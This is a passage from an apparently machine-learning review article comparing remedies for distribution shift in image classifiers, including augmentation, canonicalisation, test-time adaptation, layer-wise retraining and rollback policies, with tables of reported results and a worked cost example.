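The weighted old images represent 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.6 of the new stream. The other 40% consists of digits tilted by 30 degrees, which reweighting can't account for because the old set has none. If every new digit is tilted by 30 degrees, all the old images get a weight of zero. The weighted penalty is then zero for every network, so training has nothing to minimise.

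Even where the images overlap, uneven weights reduce the effective sample size, commonly measured as (Σw)²/Σw². For 1,000 old images with the weights above, it is 600²/850, or about 424. If a network can already fit every old image perfectly, its penalty is close to zero with or without the weights, so they may hardly affect what it learns.

The method also needs the old images. Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026) therefore rule it out in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* when only the trained network is available, as may happen when a hospital buys a classifier without the patient records used to train it.

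### Training on transformed copies

Rotating the old images fills the empty row of the table. The engineer draws an angle α for each image and trains on the rotated copy with the old label:

$$\min_\theta \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb E_\alpha\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(T(x_i;\alpha)),\,y_i\big)\Big]$$

Mondal, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023) measured the benefits and drawbacks of this in *Equivariant Adaptation of Large Pretrained Models*. They took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, retrained it on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, and tested it on upright photographs and on copies rotated to eight angles, 45 degrees apart. The eight-angle averages include the upright position. The last two rows show canonicalisation, a method that straightens each image before classification.

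| Training | CIFAR-10, upright | CIFAR-10, eight angles | CIFAR-100, upright | CIFAR-100, eight angles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small rotations only | 97.0% | 57.8% | 85.8% | 44.9% |
| Copies at any angle | 94.9% | 90.1% | 80.2% | 74.1% |
| Copies at the eight test angles | 95.8% | 94.4% | 83.0% | 79.7% |
| Canonicalisation | 93.3% | 93.0% | 78.5% | 77.5% |
| Canonicalisation, aligned with the training images | 96.2% | 95.3% | 83.4% | 82.1% |

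Training at the eight test angles worked better than training at every angle, both on upright images and on average. An engineer who knows that the scanner slipped by 30 degrees should therefore train on images rotated by about 30 degrees, and include some upright copies so that the classifier still works if the scanner is fixed.

The table also gives a rough break-even point. On CIFAR-10, eight-angle training lowers accuracy on upright images by 1.2 points and raises it at the other seven angles by about 42 points on average, so overall accuracy improves once about 3% of the images are at one of those seven angles. On CIFAR-100, it lowers accuracy on upright images by 2.8 points, and the break-even point is about 7%.

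Training on rotated images lowered accuracy on upright images much more when the network had not been pretrained on ImageNet. When Mondal and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on CIFAR-100, going from small rotations to all angles lowered its upright accuracy from 74.8% to 61.1%. They explain that most of the rotations in training are unlike anything in the upright test set, and that learning to handle them biases the network.

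Average accuracy can also hide a loss in one class. With 100 equally common classes, a fall of 20 points in one moves the average by only 0.2 points. Balestriero and colleagues in 2022 and Kirichenko and colleagues in 2023 reported that augmentation can lower accuracy on particular classes. The engineer should compare accuracy class by class before and after the repair, especially for classes that a rotation makes look alike, such as 6 and 9.

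One recent result suggests that augmentation can require very little computing time and data. In *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models*, written as a master's thesis, Mithila (2026) retrained a small set of added parameters in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that describes pictures in words. Training took about 35 minutes on one graphics card, and the thesis reports complete rotation invariance from 24 examples.

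The test doesn't support that claim. It used rotated copies of four photographs from the model's training data, so the model could have passed by memorising four descriptions. Four photographs in four orientations make 16 examples, not 24. One output printed in the thesis describes a bearded man in a yellow hat, but the photograph shows the young man whom the thesis says the model consistently described in an olive-green beanie. A convincing test would use photographs of other people.

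### Building the symmetry into the network

Augmentation encourages a network to give the same answer at every angle but doesn't guarantee it. Averaging does. If G is a set of rotations such as the four quarter-turns, and f is any classifier, then

$$F(x)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G} f(g^{-1}x)$$

gives the same output for x and for any quarter-turn of x, because turning the input only changes the order of the terms. The price is one run of the classifier for each rotation. In tests by Lindner, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring*, averaging over 16 angles raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 48.0% to 54.9% without any retraining. The test images were ImageNet objects pasted onto new backgrounds at random angles. The gain is modest, probably because many of the averaged predictions come from angles the network reads badly.

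An equivariant network builds the symmetry into its layers. It applies each filter in several orientations, records which orientation produced which response, and pools the responses at the end. A stroke detector then works on diagonal strokes as well as vertical ones. But engineers have to design such a network for a particular transformation and train it from scratch.

Lindner and colleagues compared the two approaches on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters and digits, with random rotation, shear and scaling. An ordinary network trained on transformed copies scored 83.2% on the original characters and 82.1% on the transformed ones. An equivariant network, also trained on transformed copies, scored 84.1% and 83.9%. The 1.8-point gain on transformed characters from building in the symmetry may not justify replacing a working design.

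It also applies to every class, including any it doesn't suit, which is why Wang and colleagues' invariant network misclassified so many printed 6s.

### Estimating the rotation and undoing it

Canonicalisation automates what the technician does with a known angle. A small network c looks at the image x and estimates its rotation, the program undoes that rotation, and the existing classifier p labels the result:

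$$f(x)=p\big(c(x)^{-1}x\big)$$

Kaba and colleagues proposed learning c from data and adding it to an existing classifier as a separate module. The combined system is exactly invariant if c follows the image, so that turning x by g turns the estimate by g too, or c(gx) = g c(x). Then

$$f(gx)=p\big((g\,c(x))^{-1}gx\big)=p\big(c(x)^{-1}g^{-1}gx\big)=f(x)$$

*Improved Canonicalization for Model Agnostic Equivariance* (2024) describes one way to build such a module from an ordinary network. The module passes every rotated version of the image through the network, scores each version against a fixed reference, and chooses the one with the highest score. The set of versions is the same whatever the image's original orientation, so the module chooses the same one each time.

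Invariance only makes the answers consistent. If c turned every digit upside down, the classifier would get the same wrong-way-up picture each time. Mondal and colleagues observed something close to this. When they trained c only to help the classifier, its chosen orientations for CIFAR-10 were spread around the whole circle. Their remedy was to assume that the training photographs are already upright and to add a penalty,

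$$\mathcal L_{\text{prior}}=-\log P\big(c(x)=\text{no rotation}\big)$$

averaged over those photographs. On CIFAR-100 this raised upright accuracy from 78.5% to 83.4% and the eight-angle average from 77.5% to 82.1%, better than any of the augmented networks in the table above. It still fell 2.4 points short of the unrepaired network on upright photographs, because c sometimes turned an image that needed no turning.

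The module added only 0.3% to the parameters and 7.3% to the running time of the Segment Anything Model, a large network that outlines objects. But a module that is too simple can reduce accuracy. With Mask R-CNN, another outlining network, a module with 0.2 million parameters lowered the accuracy score on upright photographs from 45.6 to 35.8, while one with 1.9 million lowered it only to 44.5.

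Lindner and colleagues' method requires no training. It tries many rotations, scales and shears of an image and keeps the version that looks most like the training data, for example the one whose embedding is closest to stored training embeddings. On the pasted ImageNet objects, where only rotation mattered, trying 17 angles raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 48.0% to 60.7%. Selecting versions by a score computed from the classifier's outputs, which favours images that are easy for the network to label, gave only 48.3%. This fits the earlier evidence that networks can label objects in strange poses with high confidence.

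On handwriting, the same method did much worse than retraining. It scored 56.1% on transformed EMNIST characters, against 82.1% for augmentation. On the original characters it scored 64.4%, against 83.2%, because it also altered images that were already upright. Adding a gate reduces this damage. The method then searches for a new version only when an image looks unusual, and accepts one only if it looks more typical. In Lindner and colleagues' trade-off curves, the gate preserves most of the accuracy on original images but loses some of the gain on transformed ones, because it skips a few that needed correcting.

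Their handwriting searches could run the network about 60 times per image, which may be too slow for a live system. They concede that augmentation can still be better when the engineer knows the transformation and can retrain. The search is more useful when the classifier can't be changed.

Dziadzio, Yıldız and colleagues (2023), in *Infinite dSprites for Disentangled Continual Learning*, tested the idea on a toy dataset of random shapes. Their network learned to undo changes of position, size and orientation, and a program then matched the straightened shape to one stored example per class. After training on 2,000 shapes, the system identified ten new ones with 100% accuracy from a single example of each, or 96% when the stored examples also included the old shapes. The network could therefore correct for rotation in classes that were absent from its training data. However, the conditions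 were ideal. The training data included the exact transformation of every image, and half of each shape was black to make its orientation clear. Dziadzio and colleagues present the system as a proof of concept.

### Adapting to unlabelled images

All the repairs so far require a description of the change, such as "rotation" or "blur". Test-time adaptation instead adjusts the classifier while it is running, using only the incoming images.

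Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale each internal feature h:

$$\hat h=\gamma\,\frac{h-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta$$

Here μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation in the training data, and γ and β are learned parameters. Noise and blur shift the mean and standard deviation, so the training values no longer match the new images. The simplest form of adaptation recomputes μ and σ from each new batch.

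Tent, a widely used method from 2021, also adjusts γ and β to make the predictions more confident. It lowers their average entropy, H(p) = −Σ p ln p, which does not depend on which label is right. The entropy is 0.69 for a prediction split evenly between "1" and "7" and 0.10 for a 98% prediction of either.

*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, 2026) separated the two steps on CIFAR-10-C, the corrupted version of CIFAR-10, using batches of 200 images. The table gives accuracy averaged over 15 corruptions.

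| Severity | No adaptation | New μ and σ only | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.9% | 90.4% | 90.9% |
| 3 | 74.9% | 86.5% | 87.6% |
| 5 | 56.5% | 79.6% | 81.4% |

Tent raised accuracy by 24.9 points at the highest severity, and 23.1 of those points came from recomputing the mean and standard deviation. It lowered accuracy in 6 of the 75 combinations of corruption and severity, all of them mild, including a drop of 1.1 points under the slightest change in brightness. The classifier was already at least 90% accurate in those cases, so there was little to repair.

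These experiments did not include rotation. Rescaling would probably help less with rotated images, because rescaling the output of a vertical-stroke detector doesn't make it detect diagonal strokes.

Tent can also collapse, meaning that the network gives nearly every image the same label. Nielen and colleagues trace this to a bias that exists before adaptation starts. Under heavy fog, an ImageNet network labelled 25.5% of photographs "geyser" before adaptation, although only 0.2% showed one. Minimising entropy then pushed the foggy images further towards the label they already had, and "geyser" rose to 99.3% of predictions. On microscope images from a new hospital, half of which showed tumours, adaptation reduced the share labelled "tumour" from 15% to zero. At another hospital, where the initial bias was milder, adaptation improved the share from 37.2% to 47.6%.

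Tent reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy to chance on a substantial fraction of the hospital pairs. The average over all pairs didn't show this, because it rose slightly, from 87.4% without adaptation to 87.9% with Tent.

Nielen and colleagues' correction divides each image's entropy by how common its predicted label has recently been. With K classes and a recent share p̂ for the predicted label ŷ, the weight is

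$$w(x)=\frac{1}{K\,\hat p(\hat y(x))}$$

An image labelled "geyser" would start with a weight of 1/(1,000 × 0.255), or about 0.004, while one with a label of average frequency would have a weight of 1. This weighting raised the hospital average to 96.5% and prevented every collapse. On ImageNet-C at the highest severity, accuracy was 49.7%, compared with 32.2% for Tent and 31.4% without adaptation.

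The correction works best when the true classes are about equally common, as they were in these hospital data. In a screening clinic, few images show a tumour, so a lopsided set of predictions may be correct, and giving both labels equal influence could do harm. When Nielen and colleagues presented the ImageNet-C images with an extremely uneven mix of classes at any one time, the gain shrank but did not disappear, and accuracy was 46.8%.

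*Adapt in the Wild* (2025) names three common conditions in which adaptation can fail or do harm: several kinds of corruption at once, small batches, and an uneven mix of classes. It finds that networks are more stable if their normalisation doesn't depend on the batch. Its method, SAR, also discards some images that would cause unusually large updates.

The hardest case is a stream that arrives one image at a time, because a single image gives a poor estimate of a mean or standard deviation. In *The Batch Size Can Be One*, Hwang, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested adaptation on such streams from ImageNet-C. With a ResNet-50 and the images in random order, Tent averaged 24.1% accuracy over 15 corruptions and scored 1.5% on fog. SAR averaged 35.9%. Some newer methods averaged over 45% but were unreliable, and on fog, recent methods collapsed in up to two-thirds of 100 runs.

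Hwang and colleagues' method, OriTTA, averaged 49.6%, scored 59.0% on fog and never collapsed in those 100 runs. Before any new image arrives, it computes a target point for each class from the classifier's frozen last layer. If a new image's embedding is already near the target for its predicted class, OriTTA adjusts the network to bring it closer; otherwise it makes no adjustment. It also keeps one image per predicted class in memory and restores the original parameters if the network starts to give many of these images the same label.

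OriTTA's targets come from the old classifier, so they can be correct only where the old labels still hold. Like Tent, OriTTA cannot learn new labels for the digits.

### Retraining only some of the layers

If the engineer can get some new labels, ordinary retraining is possible, and the type of change affects which part of the network to retrain. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) froze most of a trained network and updated one block of layers at a time on a small labelled sample, with 1,000 images for each corruption of CIFAR-10 and 5,000 for ImageNet. They also built CIFAR-Flip, which keeps the images the same but changes each label y, from 0 to 9, to 9 − y.

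| Change | No retraining | All layers | Best single block |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted images | 52.6% | 79.9% | 82.8% (first block) |
| ImageNet, corrupted images | 18.2% | 50.7% | 51.6% (first block) |
| CIFAR-10, reversed labels | 0% | 85.9% | 93.8% (last layer) |

Corrupted images called for retraining near the input, and reversed labels for retraining near the output. Lee and colleagues explain the pattern with a two-layer network, v·φ(Bx), where B is the first layer, v the last, and φ a simple nonlinear step. If a corruption turns each image x into Ax and A is invertible, replacing B with BA⁻¹ repairs the network exactly:

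$$v\cdot\varphi(BA^{-1}Ax)=v\cdot\varphi(Bx)$$

If instead the images stay the same and every correct output is multiplied by t, replacing v with tv is enough. Retraining every parameter on a small sample can do worse, because the sample doesn't show which old parameters are still useful and training may overwrite them.

A rotation is also an invertible change, but this argument doesn't fully apply to convolutional networks. Their first layer applies the same small filters at every position, so retraining it can rotate the filters that detect strokes but can't move the top of a digit back to the top of the image. Lee and colleagues tested corruptions but not rotations, so it is still an open question which layers are best to retrain for tilted digits.

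The advantage of retraining only the first layer also depends on the training algorithm. In a test on microscope images from a new hospital, with 100 labelled examples for retraining, a vision transformer's accuracy was 86.2% with no retraining, 92.3% after retraining the whole network and 95.6% after retraining only the first layer. With AdamW, a different algorithm, the figures were 96.2%, 96.4% and 96.9%, so much of the apparent benefit had come from the first model's lower accuracy before retraining.

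Finding the best block by trial takes one training run per block. Lee and colleagues also tried a shortcut that needs only one run in total. It gives each layer a higher learning rate the larger its gradient is relative to its parameters. This reached 81.4% accuracy on the corrupted CIFAR-10 images and 87.7% on the reversed labels. Both results were better than retraining all layers at the same learning rate, but worse than retraining only the best block.

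Freezing layers can also prevent collapse. Lee and colleagues tested MEMO on a stream of corrupted ImageNet photographs. MEMO uses no labels and makes a network's predictions more confident and consistent across altered copies of an image. Accuracy fell from 46.5% to 1.8% when MEMO could change the whole network and kept its changes from one image to the next, but rose to 49.0% when it could change only the first block.

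## When to retrain, wait or roll back

Concept drift, such as a swap of three class names, makes some old labels wrong. Unless someone knows exactly how the labeling rule changed, the engineer has to pay people to label new images. A label-preserving change, such as a tilted scanner, leaves the old labels correct, so the engineer needs new ones only to check the repair.

A temporary fault in the image feed can lower accuracy just as much as a permanent change. Suppose the scanner's tray has come loose, so the digits appear tilted, and a technician will refit it on Thursday. Until then, the images look the same as they would if the tilt were permanent, so no test on images or labels can distinguish the two cases, and only the technician knows which it is. A classifier retrained only on tilted digits may misclassify upright ones after the repair as badly as the old classifier misclassified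 the tilted ones.

Some faults also remove the information needed to determine the label. If a dead lamp turns every digit image black, training on those images teaches a network nothing about digits and can overwrite what it learned before.

### Retraining without concept drift

A common rule is to retrain after real drift but not after virtual drift. Oda tested this rule by applying several policies to the same alarms on artificial streams. Retraining used 2,000 labelled examples. The labelling rule changed in the SEA and STAGGER streams, while only the inputs changed in the covariate stream. The table gives average accuracy over ten runs.

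| Policy | SEA | STAGGER | Covariate | Labels used on covariate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never adapt | 0.867 | 0.604 | 0.894 | 0 |
| Always retrain | 0.917 | 0.862 | 0.896 | 2,000 |
| Retrain only after real drift | 0.917 | 0.862 | 0.894 | 0 |

On the covariate stream, using 2,000 labels raised accuracy by 0.002. Over 20,000 examples, that is at most 40 more correct answers, or at least 50 labels for each. Another policy always reweighted the old data and scored exactly the same as never adapting, because reweighting affects only later training, not the deployed model.

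The label count covers only retraining. Oda's monitor also needs labels for recent examples to detect a changed rule.

Retraining could barely improve the deployed model on Oda's covariate stream because the model was "still pointwise correct", meaning it already gave good answers for the new inputs. That result doesn't carry over to rotated images, which a classifier may never have learned to recognize. For the CIFAR-10 classifier of Mondal and colleagues, training on rotated copies raised average accuracy over eight angles by nearly 37 points. Retraining therefore helped a lot without any concept drift, and it required no new labels.

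Retraining and buying labels are separate decisions, and the common rule is wrong to treat them as one. The old labels are still usable if the labelling rule hasn't changed. Whether to retrain depends on how accurately the classifier classifies the new images, which a test on a few hundred labelled ones will show. Concept drift doesn't always require retraining either. If two classes are known to have swapped names, renaming the classifier's outputs is enough.

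After an "incomparable" result, Oda's policy resets its reference data and collects more, so Oda does not recommend keeping the model after every change in the images. If a scanner has a known tilt, collecting and labelling a full new set of images would be an unnecessary expense, because the engineer can apply the same tilt to the old images.

### Replacing stored images

Ashrafee and colleagues tested their replacement method on image classifiers that store 500 or 5,000 old labelled images and mix them into later training to avoid forgetting earlier classes. When an earlier class returns, a separate ResNet-18, trained on ImageNet, computes the entropy of its predictions for the stored and new images of that class. If the two sets of entropies differ at the 5% level in a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, the program replaces the stored images of that class.

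The detector compares images class by class, so each new image needs a label, or a reliable substitute for one, before the test can run.

The researchers compared replacement with doing nothing and with full relearning, which retrains on a complete labelled set of the changed images. The table gives final accuracy over all classes for the simplest of their five training methods. The store held 1,000 images in the last row and 5,000 in all the others.

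| Benchmark | No drift | Drift, no response | Stored images replaced | Full relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, one drift | 80.6% | 62.5% | 84.5% | 85.1% |
| CIFAR-10, one drift | 66.2% | 47.6% | 73.9% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-100, two drifts | 22.9% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 24.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet, two drifts | 9.9% | 8.3% | 10.1% | 9.7% |
| CLEAR-10, two drifts | 45.0% | 44.3% | 51.5% | 47.5% |

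Replacement did about as well as full relearning here, but less well with a small store. With 500 stored images and another of the five methods, it reached 55.1% on CIFAR-10 after one drift, while full relearning reached 64.3%.

Ashrafee and colleagues report label use only as a fraction of what full relearning uses, but we can roughly estimate the counts. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, and four classes had already appeared when the single drift occurred. If full relearning uses all of their images, it needs 20,000 labels. Replacement needs at most one label per stored image, so at most 500 with the small store and 5,000 with the large one. That is at most a fortieth of the labels for full relearning with the small store, but it could be as much as a quarter with the large one, which gave much better accuracy.

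In every row of the table, accuracy is higher after replacement than with no drift, so replacement must do more than repair the damage from drift. One possible reason is that only returning classes change their appearance, so an altered image can't belong to a new class, which leaves fewer classes to choose from. CLEAR-10 shows the same pattern with real photographs, where the early classes returned in pictures taken eight to ten years later. The time gap lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points, but replacement raised it by 7.2.

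On CLEAR-10, the detector's test on entropies detected only about half of these natural changes. The researchers switched to maximum mean discrepancy on the networks' internal features, which detected nearly all of them.

The main experiments used an image alteration called "permutation" at its highest severity, which leaves the class labels unchanged. The appendix that justifies the choice lists it with other image transformations, such as rotation and Gaussian noise, but doesn't define what it does to the pixels. In continual learning research, the word usually refers to a fixed shuffle that moves each pixel to a new position, as in Permuted MNIST. Permutation is not one of the ImageNet-C corruptions. Blur and shot noise had too little effect on the networks to be useful in the experiments, even at full strength.

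If permutation means a fixed shuffle, a person couldn't recognise most of the shuffled images, but an engineer who knew the shuffle could apply it to every stored image and keep all the labels. Ashrafee and colleagues didn't test that repair. They also left out ordinary augmentation, because altered training images disturbed their detector. Their results show that replacement works better than doing nothing, but not that it works better than the simpler repairs available after a label-preserving change.

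Deleting the old images is also risky if the old appearance can return, and the researchers concede that full replacement "may discard still-relevant sub-modes" of a class. Engineers usually delete images because memory is limited, but 5,000 images the size of an MNIST digit take up less than 4 megabytes. Unless privacy rules forbid it, an engineer can keep old images outside the training set. This is worth doing even after concept drift, because an old labelling rule can also return, as the "lobular" shape did in mammography. Each label then needs a date so that nobody mixes labels made under different rules.

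### Rolling back after a fault

The obvious remedy for retraining on faulty data is to restore the old model. In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) tested RAR, a policy built around this option. RAR retrains only if a drift detector has raised an alarm, at least 70% of the labels in the training window have arrived, and accuracy has fallen by a set amount. If there is an alarm but too few labels have arrived or accuracy has fallen only slightly, RAR alerts an operator and keeps the current model.

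RAR introduces a retrained model through a canary release. The new model first handles a fifth of the traffic and then all of it, while the old model processes the same data in the background for comparison. RAR restores the old model if the new one does clearly worse or if the incoming data look faulty. The RAR study used 13 streams of tabular data and no images.

Sadeghian and colleagues score each policy by its correct predictions minus the cost of its actions:

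$$U = N_{\text{correct}} - C_r N_r - C_a N_a - C_b N_b$$

Here N_r, N_a and N_b are the numbers of retrainings, alerts and rollbacks. Each retraining counts as C_r prediction errors, each alert as C_a and each rollback as C_b. An alert counts a twentieth as much as a retraining, and a rollback a fifth as much.

The main hypothesis was that RAR would never do meaningfully worse than simpler policies and would do much better when labels were scarce, the penalty for retraining was large or inputs were corrupted. The results did not support it. When the penalty for retraining equaled that for one error, either retraining at fixed intervals or retraining at every alarm had the highest average score on every stream. Removing the canary stage, and with it all rollbacks, raised RAR's score on 11 of the 13 streams. RAR did better when the retraining penalty was large. On four streams it beat both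 retraining policies and the policy of never responding, but only within a range of penalties. On one of them, the penalty had to equal that for between 41 and 1,013 errors.

To test rollback, the researchers subtly damaged airline records from a certain point onward, for example by changing the units of some values. The table shows the results for the damaged and undamaged records, with each retraining counted as one error.

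| Policy | Undamaged records | Damaged records |
|---|---|---|
| Never respond | 289,503 | 291,741 |
| Retrain at fixed intervals | 324,869 | 324,879 |
| Retrain at every alarm | 330,968 | 327,337 |
| RAR | 302,233 | 301,518 |

RAR rolled back at least once after the damage began in 22 of 30 runs, but it scored 25,819 lower than the policy of retraining at every alarm. It had already trailed by 28,735 on the undamaged records, so the damage can't explain the gap. Sadeghian and colleagues attribute the gap partly to RAR's training sets, which are smaller because it retrains before all the labels have arrived.

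Rollback also could have prevented little loss in this stream. Retraining at every alarm lost only about 3,600 points to the damage, or 0.7% of the 539,383 predictions. The damage continued to the end of the stream, so a model that had adapted to it kept receiving the same kind of data. A temporary fault would be a harder test, because the adapted model would soon receive clean data again.

A canary release is not enough protection in that case, because while the fault lasts, a model trained on faulty images will probably beat the sound one on the live feed and so pass the comparison. RAR therefore also checks the data for values that freeze, go missing or stray far from their usual range. This check caught 99.9% of a crude corruption but only 0.5% of the subtle one. A similar check for a camera might look for blank frames, repeated frames and unusual brightness, which would catch a dead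 lamp but perhaps not a slightly loose tray.

How long to wait after a fault also matters. After a rollback caused by corruption, RAR blocks retraining until the data have looked clean for 200 examples or a time limit expires. On the planned test stream, this did as well as a fixed ban of 5,000 examples, because neither ban was in force when the real drift arrived. The researchers then built a stream in which real drift began 500 examples after a fault ended. In all 30 runs, RAR's ban had ended before the drift began, while the fixed ban was still in force. Average accuracy was 67.0% for RAR and 62.5% for the fixed ban. The researchers chose the timing to produce this outcome, so the result shows that a fixed ban can lower accuracy but not how often it would.

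### A controller tested on images

The controller in *Drift-to-Action Controllers* chooses from a longer list of actions, and its authors tested it on images. It estimates the probabilities of covariate shift, concept drift and a change confined to one subgroup. The evidence consists of changes in the embeddings, in the entropy of the predictions and, once labels arrive, in calibration. It then weighs the expected benefit of each action against a fixed price:

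| Action | Price |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 |
| Buy one label | 0.05 |
| Recalibrate the confidence scores | 0.2 |
| Hand uncertain images to people | 0.3 |
| Adapt to unlabelled images | 1 |
| Roll back | 1.5 |
| Retrain | 12 |

Retraining therefore costs as much as 240 labels. The controller may take the cheap actions only if it can certify that the current error rate is below 20%. To do so, it buys labels for n randomly chosen recent images, measures the error rate R̂ on them, and adds a margin for chance:

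$$U_t=\hat R+\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{\pi^2n^2}{6\,\delta_t}},\qquad \delta_t=\frac{6\,\delta}{\pi^2t^2}$$

With δ = 0.05, there is at most a 5% chance that the true error rate ever exceeds the bound U_t. If U_t is above 20%, the controller sends images to people and schedules a rollback, or retraining if the last rollback was too recent.

One test stream moved between hospitals in the Camelyon17 tissue collection and later returned to an earlier hospital. Another combined corrupted CIFAR photographs, gradually changing class names and an altered subgroup. The results for the hospital stream were:

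| Method | Total price | Steps with error above 20% | Steps to recover | Lowest accuracy in any group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise alarms only | 3.2 | 46 | 210 | 71% |
| Always adapt without labels | 58.0 | 3 | 74 | 79% |
| Retrain on a schedule | 41.5 | 9 | 96 | 77% |
| Controller without certificate | 18.7 | 7 | 98 | 78% |
| Controller with certificate | 24.6 | 0 | 62 | 81% |

On the CIFAR stream, the full controller also had no steps above the limit, at a price of 21.2.

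The costs in the table are hard to reconcile with the formula. At the first step, certifying an error rate below 20% takes 180 labels even if the classifier gets every sampled image right, and about 880 if it gets a tenth of them wrong. Later steps need more because δ_t shrinks. But 24.6 units would cover only 492 labels and no other actions. The totals therefore seem to leave out most of the certification labels, so the controller may cost much more than the comparison suggests.

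When the controller hands images to people, only the images it keeps count towards the error rate. It could therefore avoid unsafe steps by handing over most of the difficult images, and the comparison above doesn't list how many the controller handed over.

Its preference for rollback makes sense when the classifier returns to an earlier hospital or an update was bad. Rollback would not help if the digits stay tilted or the names stay swapped, because an earlier version also learned from upright digits and the old names. It also does not help when a sound classifier is receiving faulty images, since nobody has changed the classifier yet.

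### How much new data is enough

After concept drift, an engineer has to decide how long to collect labels before retraining. When labels arrive 800 examples late, RAR with its standard settings retrains no earlier than 2,690 examples after the change. If accuracy has fallen by 25 points, the classifier makes about 670 extra errors over those 2,690 examples. But retraining on a handful of labels may produce a classifier no better than the old one.

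Fujiwara, Matsubara and Sakurai (2026), in *When to Retrain after Drift*, from March, propose a test called CALIPER that answers this without training any trial models. It is designed for measurements that follow one another in time, such as the readings of a car's sensors. For the latest reading, the test looks up earlier readings since the change and uses what followed them to predict what comes next. Each earlier reading gets a weight of

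$$w_i=e^{-\theta r_i}$$

where r_i is its distance from the latest one. With θ = 0, all earlier readings count equally, and a larger θ gives more weight to the most similar ones. If the total prediction error never rises as θ increases, the new data already contain enough similar cases to be informative, and the test gives the signal to retrain. It also requires a minimum effective sample size that grows with the number of measurements per reading.

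Fujiwara and colleagues compared CALIPER with fixed amounts of 128, 512 and 2,048 readings on data from motion capture, a simulated chemical plant, vehicle sensors and chaotic systems. No fixed amount was best on all of them. For one type of network, 512 readings gave the lowest error on the chemical plant and the highest on motion capture. The amounts CALIPER chose usually did about as well as the best fixed amount, which an engineer couldn't have known in advance.

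The method relies on each reading helping to predict the next, so it doesn't suit most image classifiers. For example, the digit on one envelope doesn't help predict the digit on the next. Video might suit the method, but embeddings often contain several hundred numbers, which would increase the minimum sample size accordingly.

An engineer with a digit classifier can use a simpler check: train one classifier on half of the new labels and another on all of them, then compare the two on labelled images kept aside. If the second is hardly better, more labels will probably add little. Fujiwara and colleagues reject repeated trial training as too slow for fast streams, but two runs are practical for a classifier that needs retraining a few times a year. The wait is shorter after a label-preserving change, because the engineer can make altered copies of the old images straight away.

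### One drop in accuracy, three causes

The following example uses invented costs to show how the best response depends on why accuracy fell. A classifier reads 10,000 digits a day, and its accuracy falls from 95% to 70%, which adds 2,500 errors a day. One error is the unit of cost, as in the scoring formula of Sadeghian and colleagues. Suppose that a label also costs 1 unit, a training run costs 2,000, and testing a new classifier takes 400 labels.

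The engineer can keep the old classifier, spend one day retraining on the old images together with tilted copies, or spend two days buying 5,000 labels for new images and retraining on those alone. A successful repair restores 95% accuracy. The temporary fault is the loose tray, which tilts the digits for two days. The table gives the total cost over 30 days.

| Response | Labelling rule changed | Images tilted for good | Images tilted for two days |
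|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old classifier | 75,000 | 75,000 | 5,000 |
| Retrain on old images and tilted copies | 77,400 | 4,900 | 4,900 |
| Buy new labels and retrain on them alone | 12,400 | 12,400 | 82,400 |

If the labelling rule has changed, tilted copies of the old images carry the same wrong labels as the originals. The test on 400 new images shows this, but by then the engineer has wasted 2,400 units. Only new labels fix the classifier in this case, and they cost less than six days of errors. New labels also work after a permanent tilt, but they cost 7,500 units more than tilted copies.

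In the last column, new labels do the most damage. The retrained classifier enters service just as the technician refits the tray. The figure is based on the assumption that it then misreads enough upright digits to bring accuracy back down to 70%. The 400 test images don't reveal the problem because they are tilted too. If someone notices after a day and restores the old classifier, the total is 14,900 plus the price of the rollback, instead of 82,400.

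Waiting and training on tilted copies cost almost the same during the temporary fault. But training on rotated images often slightly lowers accuracy on upright ones. A loss of one percentage point over the remaining 28 days would add 2,800 errors, so an engineer who trains on the copies should restore the old classifier once the tray is fixed. Handing all the images to clerks would cost 10,000 units a day and prevent 3,000 errors, including the 500 that the classifier made before the fault. That is worthwhile only if an error costs more than about 3.3 times as much as reading an image by hand, which may be true of a missed tumour but probably not of a misread postcode.

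An engineer who doesn't know the cause can try the tilted copies first and buy labels only if the copies fail a test. If the labelling rule has changed, this costs 17,300 in total. If all three causes are equally likely, the average cost is about 9,000, compared with 7,400 when the engineer knows the cause from the start. At these prices, buying several thousand labels for the diagnosis alone would be a mistake. After concept drift, though, the same labels can also be used for retraining. Looking at the images is free and will often show whether they are tilted.

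A small drop in accuracy may not justify any of these responses. Over 30 days, buying labels is worth the money only if the change has lowered accuracy by more than about 2.6 points, and training on tilted copies only if it has lowered accuracy by more than about 0.8 points. If a new labelling rule lowers accuracy by one point, leaving the classifier alone is the cheapest response for that month.
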